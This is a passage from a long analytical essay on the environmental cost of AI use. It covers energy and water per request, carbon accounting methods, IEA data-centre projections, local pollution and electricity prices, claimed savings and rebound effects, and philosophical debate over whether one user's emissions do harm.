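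The assumed mix of tasks is the most doubtful input. Garland and Heneghan assumed that 20 to 40% of requests are general chat and 2 to 10% are deep problem solving, but they had no measurements of what people at universities ask for. They checked the model's speeds against published tests of open models, and 12 of 13 fell within a factor of two. That check supports the estimates of energy per request but doesn't test the mix. The model's estimates may also be too low for departments with many programmers, because it adds at most 50,000 tokens of extra text to an agent's call, whereas the runs in Hausfather's logs averaged about 230,000 tokens.

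The correction largely disappears for people who only chat. Garland and Heneghan criticise a *Washington Post* article by Dunn and Zhao for comparing 100 chatbot questions to heating a burrito. On their figures, 100 requests would use 29.7 Wh at the median, but 79.7 Wh if drawn from the whole mix. Yet 100 general chat requests would use only about 26 Wh at their mean for that task. So the burrito comparison is fine for a student who asks ordinary questions, unless they also use reasoning models or agents.

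Even the corrected total of 17.3 megawatt-hours is modest at present. On Sydney's grid, generating that much electricity emits about 8 tonnes of CO2e, which is less than the average European emits in a year and typically around 0.1% of the indirect emissions that Australian universities report. Multiplying the typical figure by the number of visible messages becomes less accurate as agents spread. In a 2030 scenario with heavy use of agents, it gives a total about 15 times too low.

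### Two ways to count carbon

Google's figure of 0.03 grams of CO2e for 0.24 Wh works out to about 125 grams per kilowatt-hour, including hardware. The totals for the three example users assume 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, so Google's method would give about a third of the emissions for the same electricity.

Google's location-based carbon intensity, 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, is the average for the local grids. Its market-based figure, 94 grams, subtracts a credit for the clean electricity Google has bought under contract, regardless of where that electricity was used.

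The case for the credit is that a long contract can get a wind or solar farm built that nobody would otherwise have financed. The company has then reduced emissions, and a purely local figure leaves that out. But a contract with a plant that already exists may change nothing. A solar farm can also cover a data centre's annual consumption on paper while the data centre runs on gas every night. Garland and Heneghan raise both doubts and prefer the local grid's figure when a customer knows nothing more specific about its supplier. The same clean power could also be counted twice, once for the company that bought it and again for every household whose emissions are calculated from the grid average.

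Neither method measures the emissions from one additional kilowatt-hour of demand, which depend on which power station increases its output. If that station burns gas, Garland and Heneghan's life-cycle figure of 537 grams is closer than either of Google's. Their scenarios range from 25 grams for a low-carbon supply to 751 for a mixture of coal and gas, a thirtyfold difference for the same computing. The 400 grams used for the example users could therefore be far too high for a provider with a truly clean supply, and too low by almost half for one that relies on fossil fuels.

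### Water

Data centres use water directly when they evaporate it for cooling, and indirectly when the power stations that supply them do the same. Google counts only the direct use. Elsworth and colleagues multiplied the computers' energy use by 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, the average for Google's data centres, and got 0.26 millilitres per prompt, or about five drops. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, cites researchers who put the figure far higher when power stations are included. The difference depends on the source of the electricity, since wind and solar farms need very little water, while many coal and nuclear plants evaporate a lot.

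Other published figures range up to 50 millilitres of water per answer, nearly 200 times Google's. Altman gave about 0.3 millilitres for ChatGPT. Mistral reported 45 for a 400-token answer, and the 50 comes from an estimate for the much older GPT-3. Someone who asks 20 questions a day would use about 2 litres a year on Google's figure and 365 litres on the highest.

Some of the confusion comes from treating water withdrawal and water consumption as the same thing. Withdrawal is all the water a facility takes in, and consumption is the part that evaporates, so nobody nearby can use it again. Google's data centres consume about 80% of what they withdraw.

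The most widely repeated water error came from a simple mistake over units. In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed near Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the whole local population. Andy Masley questioned the number, and Hao acknowledged the mistake (Undark, 2025). Hao (2025) traced it to a Chilean government document that gave residential water use in litres when the figures were in cubic metres, which are a thousand times larger. Calculating the use per person would have exposed the error. For 88,000 residents, the document implied about 0.16 litres per person per day, less than a glass of water. With the correct unit, it is about 159 litres.

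Hao now puts the ratio at 1.045, so the data centre could use slightly more water than the population. Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, puts it at about 0.22. Hao's figure assumes that Google would draw the maximum it had proposed to the Chilean authorities, 169 litres a second, all year round. Critics want to reduce that figure, but Hao replies that there is no agreed reduction to apply and that companies can ask for more later. Amazon, for example, requested 48% more water for three data centres in the Spanish region of Aragon. The higher ratio is best read as a ceiling and the lower one as a guess at normal use. Hao also corrected the book's description of a global projection of 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons a year by 2027, which is the water AI would withdraw, not the water it would consume.

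The harm from using water depends on where it is used, whereas a tonne of CO2 does the same damage wherever a company emits it. A litre that evaporates in a wet region may harm nobody, but in a dry region it may come out of somebody's supply. National figures hide this difference and make the problem look small. Masley, quoted in Willison (2025), calculates that all American data centres, most of which served the ordinary internet, consumed about 0.2% of the country's fresh water in 2023. Yet even on Masley's ratio, a single building near Santiago would have used more than a fifth as much water as 88,000 people.

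A per-prompt figure therefore can't settle whether AI's water use does harm, and users can't find out which data centre processed their prompts. Google has promised that its new data centres will normally use air cooling where water stress is high. Air cooling uses more electricity than evaporating water does, so this shifts part of the environmental burden elsewhere.

### How far off the yearly totals could be

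Most of the gaps in the energy estimates make AI look cleaner than it is, but the best-known mistake about chatbots overstated their energy use. In 2023, the researcher Alex de Vries estimated that a ChatGPT request used 3 Wh, about ten times later figures. That estimate assumed a model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, running on Nvidia's A100 chips. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 0.3 Wh assumed a model that uses only about 100 billion parameters at a time, running on the newer H100 chips. Part of the difference is real progress and part is better guesswork, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much is due to each.

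The calculator EcoLogits, whose figure for a coding agent was too low, has probably overestimated the energy used for short answers. Elsworth and colleagues report that it gave between 1.83 and 6.95 Wh for a 50-token reply, many times what Google measured for its median prompt.

In the worst case, the person who asks 20 short questions a day could cause about 10 kilograms of emissions a year instead of 1. That figure assumes 0.99 Wh per answer (the top of Bahi's range), 10% more for idle machines, a doubling for training, and a data centre powered by gas at 640 grams per kilowatt-hour. At the other extreme, 0.16 Wh per answer and Google's 94 grams per kilowatt-hour give about 0.1 kilograms. The estimate is therefore uncertain by a factor of 100, but even 10 kilograms is only roughly 0.1% of an average European's yearly footprint.

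For the developer who uses coding agents 230 days a year, the low assumptions give about 26 kilograms and the high ones about 1.9 tonnes, a fifth of an average European's footprint. The high assumptions are unlikely to all hold at once. Still, the missing data could show that AI use is a major part of the developer's footprint, whereas for someone who only chats it would be minor even under the high assumptions.

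### Who discloses what

Only the companies can narrow these ranges much. Bahi found that only Google, OpenAI and Mistral had published any figure per query. ServerNews' *Конец ESG-эпохи?* (2026), a Russian summary of an August 2026 Bloomberg report, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose no greenhouse gas emissions data, have made no commitments to cut emissions and publish no sustainability reports, although both are preparing to go public.

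The usual accounting rules make it harder for outsiders to fill the gap. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a standard for company reports, Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own chimneys and vehicles, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 those from its supply chain. Kim and colleagues explain that when an AI company runs its models on rented cloud servers, the emissions fall under its Scope 3. The cloud company may also report them, but combined with those of every other customer. The protocol still has no guidance specific to AI.

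Business customers get a little more information than the public. Garland and Heneghan note that Google Cloud reports emissions for customers' use of Gemini, though not per user or per query, and that Microsoft's emissions dashboard for its office software leaves out Copilot, the AI assistant built into it. Garland and Heneghan want providers to publish the mean energy for each kind of task and the number of model calls a typical request triggers. A university could work out its own total from those two numbers.

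The European Union's AI Act is the law closest to requiring this. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, must keep technical documentation that includes energy consumption, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Annex XI, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, specifies the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used.

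This documentation is not for the public. According to the Act's recitals, reproduced by Springlex (2024), providers prepare it so that the EU's AI Office and national authorities can see it on request. The transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025) commits signatories to keep the documentation up to date and to give relevant information to firms that build products on their models. Providers may also be able to avoid the energy question, because the Green Software Foundation says the Code lets them claim an exemption if they lack critical information from the company that supplies their computing or hardware.

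It is also unclear whether the duty covers inference, which users would most like to know about. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), a legal analysis, treats inference as omitted and proposes a reading of the Act that would include it. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) describes the duty as covering both training and operations. Annex XI's wording gives some support to the narrower reading, that only training is covered. The item just before energy concerns the computing used to train the model, and the fallback for a missing energy figure refers to computing resources in nearly the same words.

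In April 2026 the Commission opened a consultation, which ran until 15 May, on how to measure energy use in both training and inference. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the answers will inform a measurement framework for the Act and the design of a possible energy and emissions label. The Commission can also amend the Act's annexes itself, through delegated acts, so it could ask explicitly for inference figures without a new law. Providers would then have to document those figures for the authorities, but a customer comparing two chatbots would see them only if the label or some other rule made them public.

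## How large is the total, and could AI's savings cancel it?

The total electricity use of the world's data centres is easier to estimate than the energy of a single request, because an analyst doesn't need to know what the machines are working on. The IEA starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship, estimates how much power each kind draws and how busy it is, and adds the overhead for cooling and power conversion. Using this method, the agency's April report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), puts the total for 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a billion kilowatt-hours), slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity. Its central projection for 2030 is about 950 TWh, or around 3%.

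Data centres' electricity use grew 17% in 2025, against 3% for electricity demand as a whole, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would still be only about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions. Other things are pushing up energy demand far more. 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), a Chinese summary of the World Energy Outlook that the IEA published in November, attributes more than 40% of the growth in energy demand to 2035 to cooling. Still, 350 million tonnes is what about 39 million Europeans emit in a year, at 9 tonnes each.

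### How much of it is AI

Data centres also store photographs, run payrolls and stream films, so AI uses only part of the 485 TWh. Spencer and Singh project that "AI-focused" data centres, which have many servers with the specialised chips that train and run models, will use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. These centres must therefore have used less than 155 TWh in 2025, which is under a third of the total. Ostrovsky estimates that AI was drawing tens of gigawatts in mid-2026. This is compatible, because 155 TWh a year averages about 18 gigawatts, and AI-focused centres increased their consumption by half in 2025 alone.

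Neither figure isolates generative AI. Companies use the same chips to target adverts and run scientific simulations, and some AI runs on ordinary servers. AI's share in 2025 may be roughly a third, and generative AI's share could be well below that.

Text chat accounts for little of data centres' electricity use. Spencer and Singh imagine ten billion requests a day, about four times ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, and allow a generous 1 Wh for each. That comes to roughly 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use. Kauf (2026) writes in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides, that with the electricity data centres use today, they could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. The usual warning that small amounts add up therefore has limited force here, even for billions of short answers. Most of the capacity that companies are building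 must be for something else, such as training, video, agents or business uses that outsiders can't see. None of the companies that publish a figure per request has said how it will divide that capacity.

Projections become less reliable the further they extend into the future. Spencer and Singh's cases for 2035 range from 942 to 1,637 TWh, with 1,193 in the middle. The 2030 figure is more certain because factories and grids limit how fast the industry can grow. A shortage of the memory that AI chips need will probably last until at least late 2027, and a gas turbine ordered now may take five years to arrive. After 2030, the total depends on how much people want AI and how long investors keep paying for it.

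### Why the total rises while each task uses less

The IEA says that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Two of the causes are measurable. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, and leading chips do 30 to 40% more work per watt each year. Together these would cut the energy per task nearly fourfold in a year. The rest presumably comes from how companies run their models, for example by processing many requests together or sending easy ones to a small model.

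The fall in energy use applies to a fixed task, but people's tasks change. Suppose a group of users sends 1,000 text questions at 0.3 Wh each, using 300 Wh in all. A year later, each question takes a tenth as much energy, so the same 1,000 would use 30 Wh. But if ten of the requests are now agent jobs at 50 Wh each, the total is about 530 Wh, roughly three quarters more than before for the same number of requests.

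The 50 Wh is Spencer and Singh's own rough estimate for an agent that reasons and calls its model four to six times, counting only the energy used by the chips. The same model uses about 0.05 Wh for a short piece of text, a thousandth as much. The number of requests has also grown. Major providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier.

Another, simpler explanation is that a data centre's owner wants its chips busy all the time, because they are a large part of its costs and electricity is a small part. The data centre's consumption depends on how many chips it has and how heavily they are used. When a more efficient model frees some of them, the company will normally use them for other work instead of switching them off.

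### Harm to the neighbours

Data centres may use 1.5% of the world's electricity, but they use as much as 20 to 30% of the electricity in the states and cities where they cluster. Spencer and Singh located 21 very large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 of them within 65 kilometres of the centre of a city of at least 100,000 people.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI powered its Colossus 1 data centre with hastily assembled gas turbines that reportedly lacked pollution controls. Such turbines emit nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 analysis by University of Tennessee researchers for TIME, which found that nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after the company installed the turbines. A before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, such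 as traffic or weather, and it doesn't measure how many people fell ill. Still, the turbines emit this gas and the timing fits, so they are the most likely cause of the spike.

Spencer and Singh describe an unnamed Tennessee site, evidently the same one, that started with more than 400 megawatts of turbines and cut back once it had a 150-megawatt grid connection. The worst of the pollution may therefore have been temporary. A figure for grams of CO2e per request would not include any of this pollution.

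Other developers plan to burn gas on site because a grid connection can take five to ten years, but it is uncertain how many will do it. Spencer and Singh count 5.6 gigawatts under construction, more than 70 in development and another 21 proposed, nearly all in the United States, while Kauf's slides two months later show an American total of 47. Satellite images from February 2026 showed that construction had not started on three quarters of the capacity the IEA could track. The agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts to be powering data centres by 2030. Whether other sites repeat what happened in Memphis will depend on their pollution controls and on how close people live.

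The effect on electricity bills is disputed. Power stations and lines cost much the same however much electricity flows through them. A data centre that uses spare capacity spreads that cost over more units of electricity and can lower the price for everyone, but one that requires new capacity can raise the price unless its owner pays for that capacity. Spencer and Singh compared changes in demand and retail prices from 2019 to 2024 across American states, the European Union and parts of Asia, and found no clear relationship between them. Ostrovsky adds that states with many data centres, such as Virginia and Oregon, often had smaller price rises than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

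More recent evidence is less reassuring. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale electricity prices in the first quarter of 2026 were 76% higher than a year before, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some observers blame the grid operator's faulty forecasts instead, and point out that Texas, which relies less on forecasts, had a much smaller rise. But the forecasts may be wrong partly because data centre developers ask for a connection at several sites and build at only one, in which case households are paying for data centres that will never be built.

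Regulators largely decide who pays. Virginia will put very large users in a separate price class from January 2027, whereas legislators in Georgia abandoned a bill to stop utilities passing data centres' costs on to consumers. Water causes similar disputes. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* mentions protests in February by communities in Johor, Malaysia, over local data centres' water use.

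### What AI could save

Defenders of AI reply that it will prevent more emissions than it causes. Their best number also comes from the IEA. Spencer and Singh estimate that wide adoption of existing AI applications in industry, transport and buildings could save 13.5 exajoules of energy in 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is about 3,750 TWh (an exajoule is 278 TWh), three times the central projection for data centres that year, so on paper a third of the savings would be enough to break even. The comparison is crude because generating a unit of electricity from gas or coal takes more than one unit of fuel, and because the emissions saved depend on which fuel people stop burning.

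Some of these applications already work. Software manages heating and air conditioning in 250,000 buildings across eight European countries, cutting demand when the grid is under strain. A Brazilian steelmaker uses AI to forecast conditions inside a blast furnace, which reduces the energy and material it needs for each tonne of iron. IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication, estimate that AI could save as much energy in transport as 120 million cars use.

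The obstacle to these savings is adoption. The estimate of 13.5 exajoules is based on the assumption that what worked in a number of case studies will work across whole industries within ten years. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest problem was a lack of digital skills. Much of their equipment isn't connected, their data are in incompatible systems, and many utilities earn a regulated return on what they build, which gives them little reason to buy software instead. The IEA includes data centres' consumption in the scenarios of its World Energy Outlook but leaves out these savings, which suggests it has more confidence in the consumption than in the savings.

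AI may also raise energy use by making people richer. Spencer and Singh used projections from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which AI makes the world economy 1.3 to 3.8% larger in 2035 than it would otherwise be. They estimate that this growth would add 6 to 19 exajoules to energy demand, enough to cancel between almost half and all of the potential savings. They rightly don't combine their figures into a single net effect, because one is a projection, another a potential and the third an exploratory calculation. The ranges are also too wide for anyone to say whether AI would raise or lower energy use overall.

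Some uses of AI work against the climate, such as helping oil companies find and extract more oil. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, cite an estimate by Microsoft employees that one deal with Exxon Mobil, to raise production by 50,000 barrels a day, could cause several times the emissions that Microsoft aimed to remove that year. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) adds the example of deep-sea mining, which AI could make cheaper. Estimates of AI's potential savings leave out such harms.

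The main difficulty here, though, is that most of the savings have little to do with chatbots. Many energy-saving systems on sale today use older and simpler kinds of machine learning. Newer ones also tend to be small models trained for one job, and Spencer and Singh say they typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than the large models behind chatbots. Those large models are the main reason data centres' energy consumption is growing. Ostrovsky also expects many of the savings to come from other kinds of AI, though he thinks large language models could help by speeding up scientific research.

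### Is a chatbot cleaner than a person?

A different argument applies directly to chatbots. In a 2024 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Tomlinson and colleagues calculated that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less CO2e than a human when writing a page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less when making an illustration. People who repeat the claim often combine the two ranges.

The human figure in the comparison is a share of the writer's total emissions, based on the time spent writing. An American responsible for 15 tonnes a year emits about 1.7 kilograms an hour, counting food, heating, car and flights, so a page that takes 50 minutes accounts for about 1.4 kilograms. The same page accounts for far less if the writer lives in India, where the yearly footprint is much smaller, which is one reason the range is so wide.

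But the writer doesn't stop eating or heating the house when a chatbot takes over the page, so nearly all of the 1.4 kilograms would have been emitted anyway. The chatbot can save only the electricity for the writer's computer. A laptop drawing 30 watts for 50 minutes uses 25 Wh, which at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour is 10 grams of CO2e. A short chatbot answer emits about 0.14 grams. Using the chatbot therefore saves almost 10 grams, provided that the writer shuts the laptop and does nothing else that emits. The saving disappears if she stays at her desk and works on the next page, and if she goes for a drive, she soon emits far more than she saved.

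The full ratio would be right only if using chatbots to write meant that fewer people existed or that people lived for fewer hours. The comparison also assumes that one AI page replaces one human page, but someone who can get a page in seconds may ask for ten versions, or for pages that nobody would otherwise have written. A chatbot's answer emits very little, but that alone doesn't mean that using it reduces emissions.

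### Rebound effects

What the writer does with her free time is an example of a rebound effect, the extra use that follows when something becomes cheaper or more efficient. Luccioni and colleagues distinguish several kinds. In a direct rebound, people use more of the thing that became more efficient. In an indirect rebound, they spend the money they save on something else, as when the owner of an economical car puts the petrol money towards a flight. In a time rebound, they fill the hours they save with another activity. If a robot does the cleaning, its owner may read a book or go shopping, and the two have very different footprints.

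Economists measure a rebound as the share of the expected saving that extra use cancels. If an improvement should save 100 units and extra use adds back 30, the rebound is 30%. Above 100%, total consumption rises, which is known as Jevons' paradox after the economist who noticed in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. If the energy per task falls tenfold, an eightfold increase in use still leaves the total 20% lower, but a twelvefold increase leaves it 20% higher. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) predicts the second outcome, or something close to it, because people buy much more computing when its price falls.

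The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. Luccioni and colleagues note that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than the year before, even though each generation was more efficient. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) contrasts the 33-fold fall in energy per Gemini prompt with Google's warning that building more AI into its products may make its emissions harder to cut. These facts show that efficiency hasn't stopped the growth, but not that it caused the growth, since companies would surely have bought more chips anyway once chatbots became popular. Luccioni and colleagues also acknowledge that analysts in the early 2000s predicted the internet would consume enormous amounts of electricity, and that gains in efficiency helped to prove them wrong.

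There is little research on how AI affects emissions outside the data centre, and some findings seem contradictory. One study, using Google's data, found that AI-assisted navigation cut emissions by 3.4% on average. Another concluded that automation at home and at work increases them overall. Both could be true, since the 3.4% figure covers fuel saved on a given trip but leaves out any extra trips people make because driving has become easier. IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia similarly worry that self-driving cars may use less energy per kilometre but draw people away from trains.

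A rebound isn't necessarily bad, since people who use more of something generally benefit from it. Masley complains in *Jevons' Paradox* that discussions usually treat it as a negative. But a rebound does mean that efficiency alone doesn't guarantee lower total emissions. Estimates of what AI could save are probably too high if they don't allow for it, and the IEA's estimate of 13.5 exajoules doesn't.

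### Can one use take credit for another's savings?

Suppose the hopeful forecast comes true, and AI in factories, lorries and heating systems saves several times the energy that data centres use. If a student then generates a picture to amuse a friend, the picture still adds its emissions to the total, because those savings would have happened without it. The student therefore can't use them as an excuse for the picture.

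Luccioni and colleagues discuss additionality, a test from carbon offsetting that fits this case. An offset is supposed to fund a reduction that would not have happened without the buyer's money. Similarly, a chatbot user who claims a share of AI's savings elsewhere has to show that her use made those savings more likely.

A chatbot subscriber might claim some credit for AI's environmental savings, because subscriptions help to pay for research and some of its results spread. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, has also improved predictions of how new materials will behave. Spencer and Singh describe an American laboratory that used AI to search for battery materials in days instead of years and found a candidate that might reduce the lithium needed by about 70%. A subscriber may therefore have contributed a little to such progress. But if she counts a contribution that small,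 she must also count her emissions, however small, and her contribution to the tools that help oil companies drill. Nobody has measured any of these well enough to say which is largest. Someone on a free account, who brings in little or no revenue, has an even weaker claim to credit.

Savings elsewhere also don't reduce air pollution for the people who live next to the turbines. Cutting a tonne of CO2 in Brazil makes up for a tonne emitted in Tennessee, but it doesn't remove any nitrogen dioxide from the air in Memphis. Luccioni and colleagues make this objection to offsets in general.

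A government deciding how much AI to permit does have reason to weigh AI's total environmental harm against its total savings. It can still judge different uses separately, as Luccioni and colleagues want regulators to do. The systems that save energy are mostly small, so a country could have nearly all of them with a fraction of the data centres that companies now plan. The climate case for AI mainly supports those systems, and a use that saves no energy has to be justified by its other benefits.

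## Does one person's use do any harm?

Data centres do harm in total, but it doesn't follow that any one user does. The three example users emit about 1, 26 and 200 kilograms of CO2e a year, while humanity emits about 36 billion tonnes of CO2. In a difference-making argument, an act is wrong because of the harm it adds. If the climate would be just as bad without the developer's 200 kilograms, this kind of argument gives the developer no reason to stop. Philosophers have argued about this for two decades, usually with a car as the example.

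### The Sunday drive

Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, asks whether it is wrong to take a fuel-hungry SUV out on a Sunday afternoon just for fun. He goes through the moral principles that might forbid it and finds none that he thinks anyone can defend. His argument about harm has three steps:

1. The drive is wrong because of harm only if it makes somebody worse off than they would otherwise have been.
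2. Climate change comes from an enormous quantity of emissions and would be just as bad without this one drive.
3. The drive therefore makes nobody worse off, and is not wrong for that reason.

This argument seems even stronger for a chatbot question. Burning a litre of petrol emits about 2.3 kilograms of CO2, as much as 16,000 short answers.

The conclusion is only that there is no duty to skip the drive. *It’s Not My Fault* allows that skipping it may be morally better, that people who don't waste fuel deserve praise, and that those who regularly waste it should perhaps feel ashamed. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What’s Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, defend the same position, and claim only that nobody is morally required to avoid emitting "reasonable amounts" of greenhouse gases for pleasure. According to a passage in Improbable Research's *‘JoyGuzzling’* (2018), they add that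 holding back "may well be optimal or virtuous". Even without a duty, there can be a pro tanto reason to avoid emissions, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh, so someone could agree with them completely and still count the emissions against a pointless AI request.

Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong reply to critics that anyone linking a single act of emitting to harm must deal with the "fiendish complexity" of the causes in between. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *How would we know if we made a climate difference?*, asks how anyone can then claim that individuals do no harm. The challenge is fair, because Sinnott-Armstrong's argument requires that a single drive hurts nobody, and if the causes are too complex to show that it hurts someone, they are also too complex to rule that out.

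Other critics avoid the problem by arguing that joyriding is a vice or sets a bad example. Skjerve and Lavik (2019) find this beside the point, because people want others to pollute less to limit the damage from global warming. A good argument for a duty to pollute less should therefore be about that damage.

### Expected harm

*Climate harms* (Cullity 2019) points out that some of the harms of CO2 emissions are deaths, which can't be divided into tiny harms spread across everyone. The harm must therefore come in jumps, rather than each gram warming the planet slightly and hurting everyone too little to notice. One possibility is that most emissions change nothing but a few trigger an extra storm or epidemic. The other is that the system is chaotic, so a small emission can cause a storm, prevent one or do neither.

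In both cases, the sensible measure is expected harm, which is the sum of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that every extra million tonnes of CO2 brings one more storm, which does $190 million of damage. Someone who emits a single tonne will almost certainly not cause a storm, but she has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, so the expected damage is $190. The expected damage is the same even if somebody else's emissions would have triggered that storm a moment later, because her tonne also brings the next storm closer, and the number of storms depends on total emissions.

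Broome (2019), in *Against Denialism*, makes the best-known argument of this kind. He calls people who think that individuals' emissions do no harm "individual denialists". Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome’s “Against Denialism*, sets out his argument in full, and a shorter version goes like this:

1. The atmosphere is chaotic, so even a small emission eventually changes the weather. Typhoons form at different times and places, and different people catch cholera.
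2. Nobody can know whether the changes from one emission will do more good or more harm.
3. When people can't know the results of an act, they should judge it by its expected value.
4. More CO2 makes harm more likely on balance, so every emission does expected harm.

Chaos alone would not establish the fourth step, since a Sunday drive might prevent a typhoon about as easily as cause one. The greenhouse effect makes harm more likely than benefit. In *Collective Action & Climate Change*, Chellappah pictures the possible results of a drive as a symmetrical curve centred slightly towards harm. Cullity reports that some experts think small disturbances usually die out before they become storms. But chaos may not be necessary, because the staircase also gives emissions an expected harm.

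Broome's argument leaves two gaps. First, it shows that a request does expected harm, whereas Sinnott-Armstrong denies that a drive does actual harm, and both may be right about most single requests. Second, expected harm doesn't by itself make an act wrong, because the act may have benefits. On Broome's own view, a person should avoid an act only if an alternative has a higher expected value, and the pleasure of the drive or the usefulness of the answer counts towards the act's expected value.

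Bakshi objects that Broome's argument would imply that breathing is wrong. A person exhales about a kilogram of CO2 a day, which is about as much as a year of asking a chatbot 20 questions a day emits. If any expected harm is enough to make an act wrong, people ought to skip a breath whenever they can. The usual answer is that breathing adds almost no CO2 to the air overall, because plants recently took the carbon in breath from the air. Bakshi thinks Broome can't use this answer, because only expected harm matters to him. But expected harm depends on how much CO2 ends up in the air, so he surely can. The objection works only against someone who thinks the slightest expected harm is always enough to make an act wrong.

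Bakshi's second objection is that staying at home also changes the atmosphere, so by Broome's reasoning it does expected harm too. This confuses changing the weather with making it worse. Staying at home leads to different typhoons, but with less CO2 in the air there is no reason to expect them to do more damage. If the driver takes a bus instead, we should compare the bus's emissions with the car's.

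A third way to resist Broome's argument is to ignore very small probabilities, as Bakshi notes some philosophers recommend. But if a million people each ignore a one-in-a-million chance of causing a storm, together they will cause one storm on average.

The main weakness is in estimating the size of the expected harm. Cullity multiplies the total harm from the world's emissions during one person's lifetime by that person's share of the emissions. He takes an estimate of 300,000 climate deaths in 2010, projects it to 540,000 a year at 1.8 degrees of warming, and assumes that this rate continues for a thousand years, which gives 540 million deaths. Someone in a high-emitting country produces about one two-billionth of the emissions, so their share of the harm is roughly a quarter of a death. If they emit 16 to 17 tonnes a year for 70 years, that is about one death for every 4,500 tonnes.

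At that rate, a year of the developer's AI use has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of causing a death, and a year of asking 20 questions a day has about a 1 in 4.5 million chance. The thousand-year projection is very rough, and Cullity regards it as a lower bound because the second degree of warming will probably do more harm than the first.

Broome (2021) estimates in *How much harm does each of us do?* that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world responds very weakly to climate change, and by about half a year if it responds moderately strongly. If these figures cover 80 years at 18 tons a year, each kilogram shortens other people's lives by between 11 seconds and 2.4 minutes in total. A year of the developer's emissions would then shorten them by between 40 minutes and 8 hours. If the estimate is anywhere near right, that is a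 real harm, but a small one compared with a year's work.

### What the damage costs in money

Broome measures expected harm by the social cost of carbon, an estimate in money of the damage that one more tonne of CO2 does. Economists run a model of the climate and the economy with and without the extra tonne and add up the difference in damage over future years. They discount later damage, counting it for less than damage today.

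In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 does $190 of damage, using a discount rate of 2%. The estimate was $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%. In 2025 the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using such estimates unless the law requires them, but that isn't evidence that the damage is smaller. Some economists now think it is much larger. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig, in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024), estimate it at more than $1,000 a tonne.

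*The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* (Kron, 2026) uses a far higher figure, about $27,000. The table shows the yearly damage from the three example users at each price.

| Price per tonne of CO2 | 20 questions a day (1 kg) | Mixed use (26 kg) | Developer (200 kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $0.12 | $3 | $24 |
| $190 | $0.19 | $5 | $38 |
| $340 | $0.34 | $9 | $68 |
| $1,000 | $1 | $26 | $200 |
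| $27,000 | $27 | $700 | $5,400 |

At $190 a tonne, none of the AI use in this table does much damage compared with what it might be worth. The developer's $38 is probably less than an hour's pay. Even Wickham's use, which emits about 780 kilograms a year, would do only about $150 of damage. He spent nearly $6,000 on tokens in six months, so a carbon tax at that rate would raise his bill by less than 2%. At $27,000 a tonne, his use would do about $21,000 of damage a year, which is more than he pays for the tokens.

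Kron's price comes from work by Archer and colleagues, who estimated what a tonne of fossil carbon will cost humanity over the next million years. They chose such a long period because some of the CO2 stays in the air for hundreds of thousands of years. They multiplied the share of world output lost each year by the size of today's economy, then added up the years. Their best estimate was $100,000 per tonne of carbon, within a range from $10,000 to $750,000. Burning a tonne of carbon produces about 3.7 tonnes of CO2, so their best estimate equals about $27,000 per tonne of CO2.

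Most of the gap between $190 and $27,000 comes from how the two methods count damage in the distant future. If a tonne of carbon did ten cents of damage every year for a million years, the undiscounted total would be $100,000. At a discount rate of 2%, the same ten cents a year is worth $5 today.

There is a good moral argument against discounting people's suffering merely because they will live later. But Archer and colleagues' method also requires an economy like today's to last for a million years without anyone removing the CO2. If people learn within a few centuries to remove a tonne from the air for $1,000, they need not suffer more than about $1,000 of damage from it after that. Cullity argues that someone who creates a threat can't excuse it by pointing out that others may avert it. That is right, but the polluter has then imposed the cost of the clean-up on those others. The $27,000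 is best read as the cost if nobody ever removes the CO2.

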